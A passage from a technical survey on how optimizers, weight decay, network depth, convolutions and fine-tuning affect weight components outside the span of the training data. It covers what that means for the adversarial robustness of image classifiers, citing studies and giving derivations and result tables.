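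Adam also updates the weights of almost-dead pixels very differently from those of dead ones. Suppose a pixel is faintly grey in only one of MNIST's 60,000 training images. With minibatches of 128, its weight receives a nonzero gradient once every 469 steps. If those gradients stay similar in size and sign, each one moves the weight by about 20η in total at Adam's usual averaging rates of 0.9 and 0.999, however faint the pixel is. For η = 0.001, that is 0.02 per pass through the data, more than half of a typical initial weight. Under plain gradient descent, the same weight would hardly move.

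### Why the rotation argument fails

The proofs by Melamed and colleagues begin by rotating the coordinates, which requires training to work the same way in any rotated coordinates. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) meets this requirement, but that Adam and sign descent work the same way only when the coordinates are reordered. Rotating the data from (1, 0.1) to the horizontal axis would turn the orthogonal direction into a dead pixel and remove the drift, so a proof in the rotated coordinates doesn't apply to Adam in the original ones.

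*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) shows that a small rotation of the data can change the boundary that sign descent and Adam learn in two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights. On one two-dimensional dataset, sign descent and Adam learn a curved boundary close to the best possible one, while gradient descent learns a straight line. After the data is rotated by 5.6 degrees, sign descent and Adam also learn a straight line, which is worse than the one gradient descent learns. In the paper's theorem, their line is x₁ = −x₂, the boundary of a weight vector along (1, 1).

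They also suggest running Adam in coordinates given by the principal directions of the average gradient, which makes training independent of rotations. This should also keep the frozen component exactly at its initial value, because every direction that never receives a gradient can then have its own axis, as a dead pixel does.

Part of the original conclusion survives even in ordinary coordinates. On data in P, the network's outputs and gradients don't depend on wᵢ⊥, and Adam computes its steps from the gradients alone. So without weight decay,

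wᵢ⊥(T) = wᵢ⊥(0) + driftᵢ

where the drift doesn't depend on wᵢ⊥(0). The orthogonal slope is therefore the random sum from before plus an independent vector. Adding an independent vector to a normal random vector with mean zero never makes a short result more likely (Anderson's inequality). It follows that the lower bound √(kℓ/(2md)) still holds for Adam at the standard scale. This is a derivation, since Melamed and colleagues state their theorems only for gradient descent. Their upper bound for small initial weights does not carry over, because the drift need not shrink with β.

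### Adaptive methods and robustness on seven datasets

In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven image datasets. They trained convolutional networks for 200 epochs without weight decay or batch normalization, and averaged the results over three random initializations. They perturbed the images with Gaussian noise and two kinds of adversarial attack, one with a limit on the perturbation's length and one with a limit on the change to each pixel. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last three columns are averages over the three perturbations, each at one strength.

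| Dataset | Clean: SGD | Clean: Adam | Clean: RMSProp | Perturbed: SGD | Perturbed: Adam | Perturbed: RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.0 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.2 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 78.0 | 67.6 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 90.5 | 63.2 | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (top five guesses) | 84.7 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.7 | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.1 | 96.5 | 96.4 | 69.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 |
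| Caltech-101 (top five guesses) | 86.0 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 71.4 | 55.0 | 53.2 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 89.4 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 67.6 | 58.9 | 58.0 |

Clean accuracy differs by at most 2.4 points, but under perturbation SGD is 3 to 16 points more accurate than the better adaptive method. The order sometimes reverses for the mildest perturbations, as with slight noise on MNIST, where Adam scored 98.9% and SGD 98.6%. SGD with momentum was about as robust as plain SGD. Momentum keeps the updates inside the span, so this is what we would expect if leaving the span caused the difference.

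To find out where the sensitivity lies, Ma and colleagues wrote each image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Networks trained on images without their finest or weakest patterns still classified the original test images well, even with more than half of the patterns removed. They call such patterns irrelevant frequencies. Ma and colleagues then divided the patterns into ten bands of equal size and added noise to the test images in one band at a time. In a linear model, the effect of such noise is proportional to the length of the weight vector's component in that band.

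Noise in the coarsest band reduced the accuracy of all networks by a similar amount. As the bands got finer, the effect on networks trained with SGD quickly fell to zero, but networks trained with Adam or RMSProp still lost accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were highly vulnerable to noise in the sixth to eighth bands.

Irrelevant frequencies in real images are weak but present, so the corresponding weights still receive gradients. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Adam pushes weights out of the span or learns faint patterns inside the span faster than SGD does.

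### Sign descent with three pixels

Linear regression on three-pixel inputs isolates the first effect. Each input is a mixture of a uniform pattern (1, 1, 1) and a slope pattern (1, 0, −1), so the middle pixel is always the average of the other two. The only direction orthogonal to both patterns is the fine pattern (1, −2, 1)/√6, and no input has a component along it.

Gradient descent keeps the initial weight on the fine pattern, but sign descent can change it, depending on which part of the gradient is larger. If the uniform part is larger, all three entries have the same sign, and the step η(1, 1, 1) stays in P. If the slope part is larger, the signs are (1, 1, −1) or a similar combination, and the step changes the weight on the fine pattern by 0.82η.

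In Ma and colleagues' example, the two patterns have variances of 0.01 and 0.0025, the true weights are 5 and 10, and the step size is 0.01. The uniform part dominates for about the first 110 steps. The slope part then dominates for about 530 steps, all of which push the fine weight the same way. After that, the weight on the uniform pattern oscillates around its true value and the new pushes on the fine weight cancel, but nothing in the data reverses the earlier pushes.

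They measured a squared error 1.146 times as large for sign descent as for gradient descent under the worst perturbation of a fixed length. Their theory predicts a ratio between 1.04 and 1.15. The measured ratio implies a fine weight with a magnitude of about 4.3, more than 200 times its starting value of 0.02. But the whole weight vector is only 7% longer, so this example alone cannot account for the large gaps between real networks.

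The theory assumes that the starting weights are tiny compared with the true weights, and that the slope pattern has less than a third of the uniform pattern's variance. Ma and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is always more robust in this setting, but their conclusion depends on the starting weights being tiny. If the fine weight started at −4.3 and the drift were +4.3, sign descent would bring the weight to zero. With random starting weights, the drift increases the fine weight's magnitude on average, but not for every seed.

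The extra sensitivity in this model therefore comes from the optimizer, because the initial component is present under both methods and the drift would appear even if the fine weight started at zero. The drift's direction depends on the data and the pixel axes, so when the starting weights are small it should recur across random seeds, unlike the frozen component. The deep networks share an initialization scheme and use no weight decay, which suggests that the optimizer also causes their extra sensitivity, though not necessarily through drift out of the span.

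Ma and colleagues suggest a more general cause, an increase in the network's Lipschitz constant. This constant is the most that the output can change per unit of input change. Their upper bound on it was lowest for SGD on all seven datasets. On CIFAR-100, however, the bounds were 40.4 for SGD and 41.9 for Adam, too close to explain a ten-point gap in accuracy.

### Muon keeps the frozen component

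Muon is a recent optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. For the first layer, the gradient matrix G has one row per neuron, and each row is a weighted sum of training inputs. Muon factors G, or its running average, as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the nonzero singular values, and uses UVᵀ as the update. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) describes this as keeping the gradient's singular directions while making their strengths equal.

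*Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) writes the same update as

(GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G

Multiplying G from the left only mixes its rows, so every row of the update is still a weighted sum of training inputs, and the frozen component keeps its initial value. (If GGᵀ has no inverse, the formula applies to its nonzero part.) As with gradient descent, adding momentum doesn't change the frozen component. Neither does the Newton–Schulz iteration that Muon uses to approximate the formula, because each round also multiplies the matrix from the left. For data along (1, 0.1), a Muon step is parallel to (1, 0.1).

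This consequence for off-manifold directions is a derivation, and none of the Muon papers named in this section states or tests it. In practice, according to *Error Feedback for Muon and Friends* (2025), Muon trains only the hidden layers, while AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, trains the first and last. Even in a network trained with Muon, then, the layer that receives the image would drift as it does under Adam.

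Muon raises small singular values of the update towards one, so it can learn directions with small but nonzero variance almost as fast as high-variance ones. Like second-order methods, it should replace the initial weights in those directions sooner than gradient descent would, and also fit noise sooner.

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that image classifiers trained with Muon were more robust to corrupted ImageNet images than those trained with Adam or SGD. SGD and Muon both preserve frozen components, so the difference between those two must come from what the networks learn. Ruan and colleagues attribute it to larger margins between classes.

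### Two kinds of weight decay

Under plain gradient descent, penalizing the weights in the loss is equivalent to shrinking them directly, but under Adam the two differ greatly. AdamW uses decoupled decay, which multiplies the weights directly by 1 − ηλ and keeps the decay out of the running averages.

AdamW therefore shrinks a dead pixel's weight at the same rate as gradient descent with the same η and λ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, reducing the weight by the factor of 39.6 from Corollary 6.2 takes about 368,000 steps, or 784 passes through MNIST in minibatches of 128.

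If the penalty is part of the loss, the gradient for a dead pixel's weight is only λw. Adam divides this gradient by its own typical size, so λ cancels and the weight initially moves towards zero by about η per step. A weight of 0.036 would nearly vanish within a few hundred steps for almost any positive λ. For pixels that vary, the data gradient makes the divisor √b much larger, so the same penalty has far less effect.

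AdamW's weight decay and a penalty in the loss also affect the drift differently. In the example with data along (1, 0.1), AdamW removes the initial component over time, but each new update is a multiple of (1, 1). With weak decay, the weights settle near (0.91, 0.91), so the orthogonal component of 0.81 remains. With the penalty in the loss, Adam can settle only where the full gradient is zero, which requires the weights to lie in the span of the data.

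| Optimizer | Weight on an always-zero pixel | Orthogonal component for data along (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent or Muon | Keeps its initial value | Keeps its initial value |
| Gradient descent or Muon with decay | Shrinks by 1 − ηλ per step | Shrinks by 1 − ηλ per step |
| Adam or sign descent | Keeps its initial value | Initial value plus drift |
| AdamW | Shrinks by 1 − ηλ per step | Initial value fades, drift remains |
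| Adam with a penalty in the loss | Falls by about η per step at first | Vanishes if training converges |

### Training data that supply the missing directions

Instead of changing the optimizer, one can change the inputs so that gradients reach the frozen weights. Deliberately added noise does this, and so can data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images. Whether an augmentation helps depends on whether it extends the span:

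- Changing the contrast by multiplying all pixels by a constant adds no direction, and neither does averaging two images.
- Adding a constant brightness to every pixel adds at most one direction.
- Mirroring can at most double the dimension of the span.
- Shifting digits by a few pixels brings strokes into the empty border and can free many dead pixels.
- Blacking out random patches separates pixels that were always equal, but leaves dead pixels dead.

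Adding a new direction to the training data doesn't guarantee that the weight along it will become small. Training on shifted digits, for example, teaches the network to use border pixels rather than ignore them, and gradient descent changes the weights on rarely lit pixels slowly.

Adversarial training targets the leftover weights more directly, because it perturbs the inputs along whatever directions currently affect the output. In a linear model with weights of length 1, an attack of length 2, a loss derivative of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the update rule derived earlier shrinks w_⊥ by about 2% per step. At that rate w_⊥ halves in about 35 steps, compared with 13,900 for weight decay in the earlier MNIST example. The shrinking slows as the model becomes more confident on attacked inputs.

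An attack that changes every pixel by up to 0.3 acts on each dead pixel separately. It brightens pixels with positive weights in images of class −1 and pixels with negative weights in images of class +1. In both cases, the gradient step moves the weight towards zero. With the same derivative and step size, each step changes the weight by 0.003, so about a dozen steps would reduce a typical initial weight to zero.

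The optimizer still matters during adversarial training. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Accuracy under that attack was 45.8% with SGD, 43.9% with Muon and 39.6% with AdamW. This ranking is consistent with the idea that updates that leave the span make a network less robust than updates that stay in it. But AdamW also had much lower accuracy on clean images, 65% compared with about 78% for the other two, so it may simply have trained the network less well.

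## Deeper networks, convolutions and curved data manifolds

The theorems of Melamed and colleagues cover fully connected networks with one hidden layer and data in a flat subspace. The conservation proof extends to fully connected networks of any depth because the first-layer gradients are weighted sums of training inputs. Depth changes only how strongly the frozen weight component affects the output. Convolutions and curved data, however, can leave a network with no frozen component.

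### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, with no ReLUs between them. Its output is w · x, where the end-to-end weight vector w is the product of the matrices. With L = 1, it is an ordinary linear model.

He and colleagues analyse training with very small steps from a balanced start, in which neighbouring matrices satisfy Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ. If J is the loss as a function of w, then w follows the equation

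dw/dt = −‖w‖^(2−2/L) [∇J + (L − 1)(w · ∇J) w/‖w‖²]

For data in P, the gradient ∇J lies in P. Only the second term, a multiple of w itself, has a component perpendicular to P, so

dw_⊥/dt = −(L − 1) ‖w‖^(−2/L) (w · ∇J) w_⊥

The right-hand side is a multiple of w_⊥, so w_⊥ keeps its direction while its length changes. The sign of the multiplier depends on w · ∇J, the rate at which the loss changes when all of w is scaled up. w_⊥ grows if larger outputs would reduce the loss and shrinks if they would increase it. Under the logistic loss, larger outputs always reduce the loss once every example is classified correctly, so w_⊥ then grows for as long as training continues.

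The same equation gives the growth rate of ‖w‖. Comparing the two rates yields

‖w_⊥(t)‖ = ‖w_⊥(0)‖ · (‖w(t)‖ / ‖w(0)‖)^((L−1)/L)

In a balanced network, each layer contributes a factor of ‖w‖^(1/L) to the length of w. The first layer's orthogonal part is frozen, so only the other L − 1 layers make it grow, which explains the exponent. For this kind of network, the formula confirms the earlier rough estimate that the orthogonal slope grows like the output to the power (L − 1)/L. The share of w that lies outside P still shrinks as w grows, but slowly in deep networks. If w becomes 100 times longer, that share falls by a factor of 10 with two layers and by only 1.6 with ten.

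In the table, P is the horizontal axis, the loss is the squared error, and the best horizontal weight is 1. The entries are the final vertical weights for two starting points.

| Number of layers L | Start at (0.2, 0.8) | Start at (2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 0.40 |

Theorem 2.4 of the paper proves both effects for a data subspace of any dimension. The region where w · ∇J is negative is a cylinder, and its cross-section in P is an ellipsoid through the origin and the solution w*. If training starts inside the cylinder and never crosses its surface, w_⊥ grows. If it starts beyond the plane that touches the cylinder at w*, again without crossing the surface, w_⊥ shrinks, and its final squared length is at most

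‖w_⊥(0)‖² − (L − 1)‖w_⊥(0)‖² · (‖w_P(0)‖² − ‖w_P(T)‖²) / (L‖w_P(0)‖² + ‖w_⊥(0)‖²)

For the start at (2, 0.8) with five layers, this bound limits the final vertical weight to 0.52, close to the actual 0.47. He and colleagues call the shrinking a regularization effect of depth and the growth a side effect. They prove the no-crossing condition only for starts inside the cylinder and inputs that vary equally in every direction of P, and only until the weights come close to the solution.

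The length formula also explains why the ten-layer run that started at (−2, 1) stalled near the origin. The horizontal weight passes through zero on its way to a positive value, and at that point w consists of w_⊥ alone. On noiseless data, the formula gives w a length of about 0.0007 there, and Theorem 2.3 implies that a deep linear network moves away from the origin very slowly when w is that small.

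Independently drawn random layers are not balanced. In that case, w_⊥ is still a combination of the frozen first-layer vectors, but the later layers can change the proportions and therefore the direction of w_⊥.

### Bounds for deep ReLU networks

With ReLUs, the end-to-end weights differ from input to input, so He and colleagues bound the change in output instead. Theorem 3.1 concerns a network with one hidden layer and a perturbation z perpendicular to P. It bounds the squared change in output, integrated over all inputs in a cube within P, by a sum over the neurons. In simplified form, neuron i contributes

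uᵢ²(wᵢ⊥ · z)² Vᵢ + C uᵢ² |wᵢ⊥ · z|³ / (3‖wᵢP‖)

Here Vᵢ is the volume of the part of the cube where the neuron is active, and C is the area of the cube's largest cross-section. The first term covers inputs where the neuron is active. The second covers a thin strip of inputs where z switches the neuron on or off. The strip gets thinner as the trained part wᵢP gets longer. Training determines every quantity in the bound except the weights wᵢ⊥, which the paper calls "untrainable".

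The proof sums over the neurons using the triangle inequality, which requires a factor of m that the printed theorem omits. Without this factor, the sum is still about right on average for small perturbations and random orthogonal weights, because the changes in different neurons are uncorrelated.

Theorem 3.2 extends the bound to L layers by multiplying it by the squared operator norm of every weight matrix after the second. The operator norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector, so with four further matrices of norm 2, the output could change 16 times as much. Narrow later layers don't prevent this, because the network can't learn to suppress orthogonal perturbations that are absent from the training data. Corollary 3.1 shows that the bound for normally distributed orthogonal weights grows with β², ℓ and the widths of the first two hidden layers, and He and colleagues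 suggest considering the second width when choosing β.

He and colleagues also measured the effect directly by training ReLU networks of several depths, with 100 neurons per hidden layer, on 5,000 points from a three-dimensional subspace of a five-dimensional space. They varied only the starting size of the orthogonal weights. After 100 epochs of SGD, the squared change in output off the subspace was proportional to the square of that starting size. This isolates initialization as a cause of off-manifold sensitivity in deeper ReLU networks, although on an artificial regression problem. The three-layer experiment by Melamed and colleagues supports the same conclusion for projected MNIST.

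### Convolutional filters

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to the patch of pixels at every position, so the filter's gradient is a weighted sum of patches from all positions in all training images. In the first layer, gradient descent therefore changes the filter only within the span of these patches, and the span of whole images no longer matters.

A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights and fits into an MNIST image at 676 positions, so the 60,000 training images supply about 40 million patches. A pixel in the corner may be black in every image, but the filter applied there has learned from strokes elsewhere, so the 65 dead pixels don't keep any of its weights at their initial values.

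Components of a convolutional filter stay exactly at their initial values only if every patch shares some regularity. For example, if grey photographs have three identical colour channels, a 3 × 3 filter has 27 weights, but the patches span at most nine dimensions. The filter's components in the other 18 directions keep their initial values, and tinting an image would make them affect the filter's output.

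Ordinary image patches have small but nonzero variance in their finest patterns. Suppose neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95, which falls off geometrically with distance along rows and columns. Then 3 × 3 patches vary about 7,000 times less, in variance, along the finest, checkerboard-like pattern than along the uniform one. If a linear model's step size lets it learn the uniform pattern in one step, halving the error in the weights along the finest pattern takes about 4,900 steps. For a 7 × 7 filter, it takes about 37,000. The initial high-frequency weights can therefore survive a short training run but fade in a long one.

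The evidence on real networks is indirect. Ma and colleagues trained convolutional networks with SGD for 200 epochs, without weight decay, and found them almost insensitive to noise in the finest frequency bands. This suggests little of the random high-frequency component still mattered. But random noise is a weak test, because an attacker could align a perturbation with whatever remained.

Freezing can also occur after the convolutional layers. Many small networks feed the output of their last convolution into a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each position. At positions where the filters cover only dead pixels, a given channel always has the same activation. The fully connected weights on those positions receive equal gradients, so the differences between them keep their initial values. If an attacker lights up some of the dead pixels, the network applies random weights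 to the resulting activations. This could have contributed to the vulnerability of the padded digits if the networks had such a layer. A network that averages each channel over all positions before classifying avoids this kind of freezing because it has no separate weights for each position.

### Curved manifolds

If a curved manifold lies inside a proper subspace P, the theorems of Melamed and colleagues already apply to directions perpendicular to P. The difficult case is a direction that is perpendicular to the manifold at one point but lies in the span of the data.

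On the unit circle in the plane, for example, ℓ = 0 and no first-layer weights freeze, but each point still has a radial normal direction. In a ReLU network without biases, moving the input along this direction cannot flip the prediction before the input reaches the centre, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

Other models on the same circle can keep some of their initial behaviour. Take

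f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃‖x‖²

and train it to output x₁. On the circle, ‖x‖² is always 1, so θ₀ and θ₃ receive equal gradients and their difference never changes. If all parameters start at zero, training ends at f(x) = x₁, and the point (1, 0) has to move all the way to the centre to reach the boundary. If training starts with θ₀ = −1 and θ₃ = 1, it ends at x₁ + ‖x‖² − 1, and a move of 0.38 towards the centre is enough. The inputs span the plane, but the features that the model computes from them do not span the feature space.

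ReLU networks with biases have a weaker form of this problem. If a neuron is active only on a short arc, extending α radians to either side of a point, the arc is nearly a straight line, so a radial change in the neuron's weights and an opposite change in its bias almost cancel on the data. Treating the bias as a weight on a constant input of 1, the average squared component of the data along that combination is about α⁴/90, compared with α²/3 along the arc. For α = 0.3, or 17 degrees, the neuron learns the radial combination about 330 times more slowly than the direction along the arc. This combination gets closer to being exactly frozen as the manifold becomes flatter within the neuron's active region.

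Melamed and colleagues state the general question as Open Problem 7.1. For a network trained on labelled samples from a manifold M, they ask under what conditions on M, the data distribution and the network a point x₀ on M has a small adversarial perturbation perpendicular to the tangent space at x₀.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) continues the work on flat data by proving that trained two-layer networks are almost linear in directions perpendicular to the data subspace, meaning that the gradient's length changes little over a limited distance. This kind of near-linearity was the missing step in the earlier suggestion for removing the width condition from Theorem 5.1. The proof assumes a linear subspace, so it does not answer the question about curved data.

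### Do adversarial examples leave the manifold?

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) tests the idea on trained networks, using a dataset built to have a known manifold. The dataset consists of 28 × 28 pixel images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A differentiable program draws the letters, so the researchers could search for the valid letter closest to any altered image. They also used EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, and approximated its manifold near each image by the subspace through the image's 50 nearest neighbours.

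They attacked convolutional networks with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and stopped as soon as the prediction flipped. For the 4,377 adversarial examples on the synthetic letters, the closest valid letter was almost always the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, so the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold. The 3,837 examples on EMNIST gave the same result.

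However, almost any perturbation would pass this test in high dimension. If a letter has about six continuous degrees of freedom, the perpendicular part of a random perturbation in 784 dimensions has 99.6% of the perturbation's length. For a 50-dimensional subspace, the figure is 97%. The measurement shows that the attacks do not mainly follow the manifold, but it does not show that the networks are unusually sensitive perpendicular to it.

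Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the variables that generate an image, such as a letter's rotation. These examples were much harder to find, and they change the image in meaningful ways, for instance by removing the tail of an 8. More training data made networks more robust to them but had no clear effect on robustness to ordinary attacks. Frozen weights and weights learned from cluster offsets would both produce this pattern, because adding data from the same manifold removes neither.

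The study does not isolate the effect of initialization. It varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 but always drew the initial weights the same way. The first-layer filters cover 4 × 4 pixels of a grey image, and patches from thousands of characters should span all 16 dimensions. Frozen first-layer weights are therefore an unlikely cause of the vulnerability, although some directions could have frozen in the fully connected layers. The networks were trained using Adam with weight decay, and the effect on frozen weights depends on the type of decay. A penalty in the loss would quickly remove them, but decoupled decay would shrink them by less than 1% over the whole run.

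### Boundaries that cling to the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that training itself brings the decision boundary close to the data. In their account, the boundary first moves close to the whole data manifold, usually within a few epochs, and then slowly forms shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. A steep slope perpendicular to the manifold makes this easier, because a slight bend in the boundary can then separate neighbouring examples. The same slope lets an attacker cross the boundary with a short perpendicular step.

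They show both phases in two-layer networks trained on a diagonal line in the plane and on a plane in three dimensions. These examples may exaggerate the first phase. In hundreds of dimensions, the boundary of a randomly initialized two-layer network already lies close to the data, about 1 away from a typical image of length 28. In two or three dimensions, the same distance is comparable to the length of an input, so the boundary has to move visibly before it clings to the data.

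The frozen-weight argument is compatible with the model, even though Shamir and colleagues say that large perpendicular gradients develop during training. In the deep linear formula, a frozen first-layer component can have a growing effect as later layers grow. When the data plane does not pass through the origin, as in their illustration with a plane at height 0.5, the first-layer weights in the vertical direction also train.

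For flat data through the origin, setting every orthogonal weight to zero at the start can separate the two accounts. The orthogonal slope then stays at zero under gradient descent, even if a steeper one would help fit the labels. The seven-point experiment by Melamed and colleagues, in which smaller initial weights moved the boundary away from the data, comes close to this test and suggests that fitting the labels does not require a boundary that stays close to the data. The 2021 toy experiments show how the boundary moves, but not whether it would move that way from smaller initial weights.

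Shamir and colleagues also apply their model to an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues that bears on the role of initialization. One network turns images of cats and guacamole into adversarial examples of the opposite class. A second network starts from new random weights and trains only on these altered images and their wrong labels, yet it classifies many unaltered test images correctly.

If the perturbations followed only the first network's frozen weights, the second network should misclassify unaltered images. Such perturbations are perpendicular to every natural image, so whatever the second network learned about them would have no effect on unaltered images, and the visible content of the training images would teach it the wrong labels. Since the second network succeeds on unaltered images, some of the perturbations must contain patterns that the first network learned from the data.

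In Shamir and colleagues' explanation, the altered cats lie slightly below the original manifold and the altered guacamoles slightly above it. The second boundary first clings to this distorted surface, then bends halfway back, leaving the original images on their correct sides. But a flat boundary along the original manifold would already separate the altered images with a larger margin, so the explanation depends on training going through the clinging phase first.

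### Class regions that nearly fill the input space

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measure the set of images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they start from random pixels and follow the gradient until the network gives the class a probability above 90%. They then compute the participation ratio of the samples, (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²), where the λ's are the variances along the principal directions. This ratio equals d if all variances are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero.

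For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. If a class region extends in nearly every direction, any image should be close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust to attacks, but even the most robust had a ratio of around 250.

The sampling method accounts for part of this result. Strictly, the region has 3,072 dimensions for every such network, because a confidently classified image stays confidently classified after a small enough change. The participation ratio instead reflects how far the samples move from their random starting points. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples remain almost as spread out as the initial noise. Salvatore and colleagues find that this distance approaches zero as the measured dimension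 rises, so the dimension and the distance are not independent evidence.

The same caution applies to the samples' frequency content. Power in natural images falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency, whereas samples from ordinary networks have a flat spectrum. Random pixels also have a flat spectrum, so the samples' flat spectrum does not show that the filters kept their random high-frequency weights.

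The comparison across networks also does not show what causes the large class regions, because the networks differ mainly in architecture and adversarial training, which changes both learned and frozen weights. Repeating the measurement on otherwise identical networks with different initialization scales would show how much of the regions' dimension comes from the starting weights.

*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* trains networks layer by layer with a penalty that controls the ratio of between-class to within-class distances. In fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the deeper layers withstood noise and single-step attacks better. Under plain gradient descent, such a penalty would not change the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to the span of the inputs, so any gain against perturbations in those directions would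 have to come from how the network uses those weights.

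## Fine-tuned and Bayesian networks: the same mechanism from other starting weights

Gradient descent never changes w_⊥, the component of the weights perpendicular to the training inputs. The proof holds for any starting weights, not only the random ones discussed so far. If the weights come from earlier training on other data, this preserved component may be useful, and the trouble comes from changes to the rest of the weights.

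### Pretrained features that no longer match

Fine-tuning continues training an existing network on a smaller dataset for a new task, usually with a new output layer, called the head. Linear probing trains only the head. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compares the two methods on inputs like the fine-tuning data (in-distribution) and on inputs from a different source (out-of-distribution), such as photographs for a network fine-tuned on sketches.

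Their theory uses the model f(x) = v · Bx, where the pretrained matrix B turns the d input values into k features and the head v combines the features into an output. If the fine-tuning inputs span P, the conservation proof applies to each row of B. So the features Bu of any direction u perpendicular to P stay at their pretrained values, while the features of directions in P change. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, and it matters because the same head v acts on both sets of features.

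Suppose the one pretrained feature is (0.6, 0.8) and the correct weights are (3, 4), five times the feature. The fine-tuning inputs lie on the horizontal axis. Linear probing sets the head v to 5 and recovers (3, 4) exactly. Fine-tuning with small steps from v = 0 increases the head and the feature's horizontal entry together, and stops at v = 1.68 with the feature (1.78, 0.8). The resulting weights, (3, 1.34), give correct outputs on the horizontal axis, but the vertical weight is only a third of what it should be. This happens because the feature's vertical entry is still 0.8, while growth in the horizontal entry made the head stop before it reached 5.

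### An error that early stopping cannot avoid

In the example, the vertical weight rises from 0 to 1.34 and is never close to 4. Theorem 3.3 of the paper proves a general version for gradient flow. If E is the mean squared error on out-of-distribution inputs, then at every moment of fine-tuning

√E ≥ √λ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

- w* is the correct weight vector, and v* is the head that produces it from ideal features.
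- λ is the smallest average squared component of the out-of-distribution inputs along any direction.
- θ is the largest principal angle between the span of the pretrained features and the space perpendicular to P.
- φ² = |(v₀ · v*)² − ‖v*‖⁴| measures how far the starting head v₀ is from v*.
- ε bounds the error in the pretrained features.

The proof uses a quantity that gradient flow conserves, vvᵀ − BBᵀ. Because the features perpendicular to P are fixed, the error there can be low only if the head is close to v*. But if the head moves far from its start, the features in P must also change, which causes errors in P. In the example, with λ = 1 and ε = 0, the theorem guarantees a root-mean-square error of at least 0.56, and the final error is 2.66.

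The bound is positive only if the pretrained features are good. As ε goes to zero, the out-of-distribution error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning, if the features are neither aligned with P nor perpendicular to it. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has lower in-distribution error than linear probing because it can adapt them.

### Probing first

One remedy motivated by the theorem is to train the head by linear probing, then fine-tune the whole network from there. Kumar and colleagues prove that this gives zero out-of-distribution error if the pretrained features are perfect. In that case, however, the probed head already fits the data, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. They present the result as a first step, and the evidence for the remedy is mainly experimental.

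They fine-tuned image classifiers and tested them on ten distribution shifts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | In-distribution average | Out-of-distribution average | Sketches to other styles | CIFAR-10 to STL | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 82.4 | 92.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 85.1 | 82.7 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 90.7 | 93.5 |

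Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers tried to replicate the original datasets. When Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point using out-of-distribution accuracy, linear probing still led by 67.1% to 61.3%. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning won both in and out of distribution, as the theory allows. The largest gap, on sketches, is not entirely specific to the shift, because fine-tuning was also five points worse than probing on held-out sketches.

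The experiments support the mismatched-head explanation better than the exact-freezing one. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. If the out-of-distribution images differed mainly in untrained directions, their features should have moved much less. Most of these networks were convolutional, so they probably had few frozen first-layer directions.

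Probing first reduced both movements to about 0.001. Besides the head's better alignment, its larger weights may be part of the reason. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) points out that probing makes these weights larger, so the features have to move less to change the output by a given amount.

### Later work on fine-tuning

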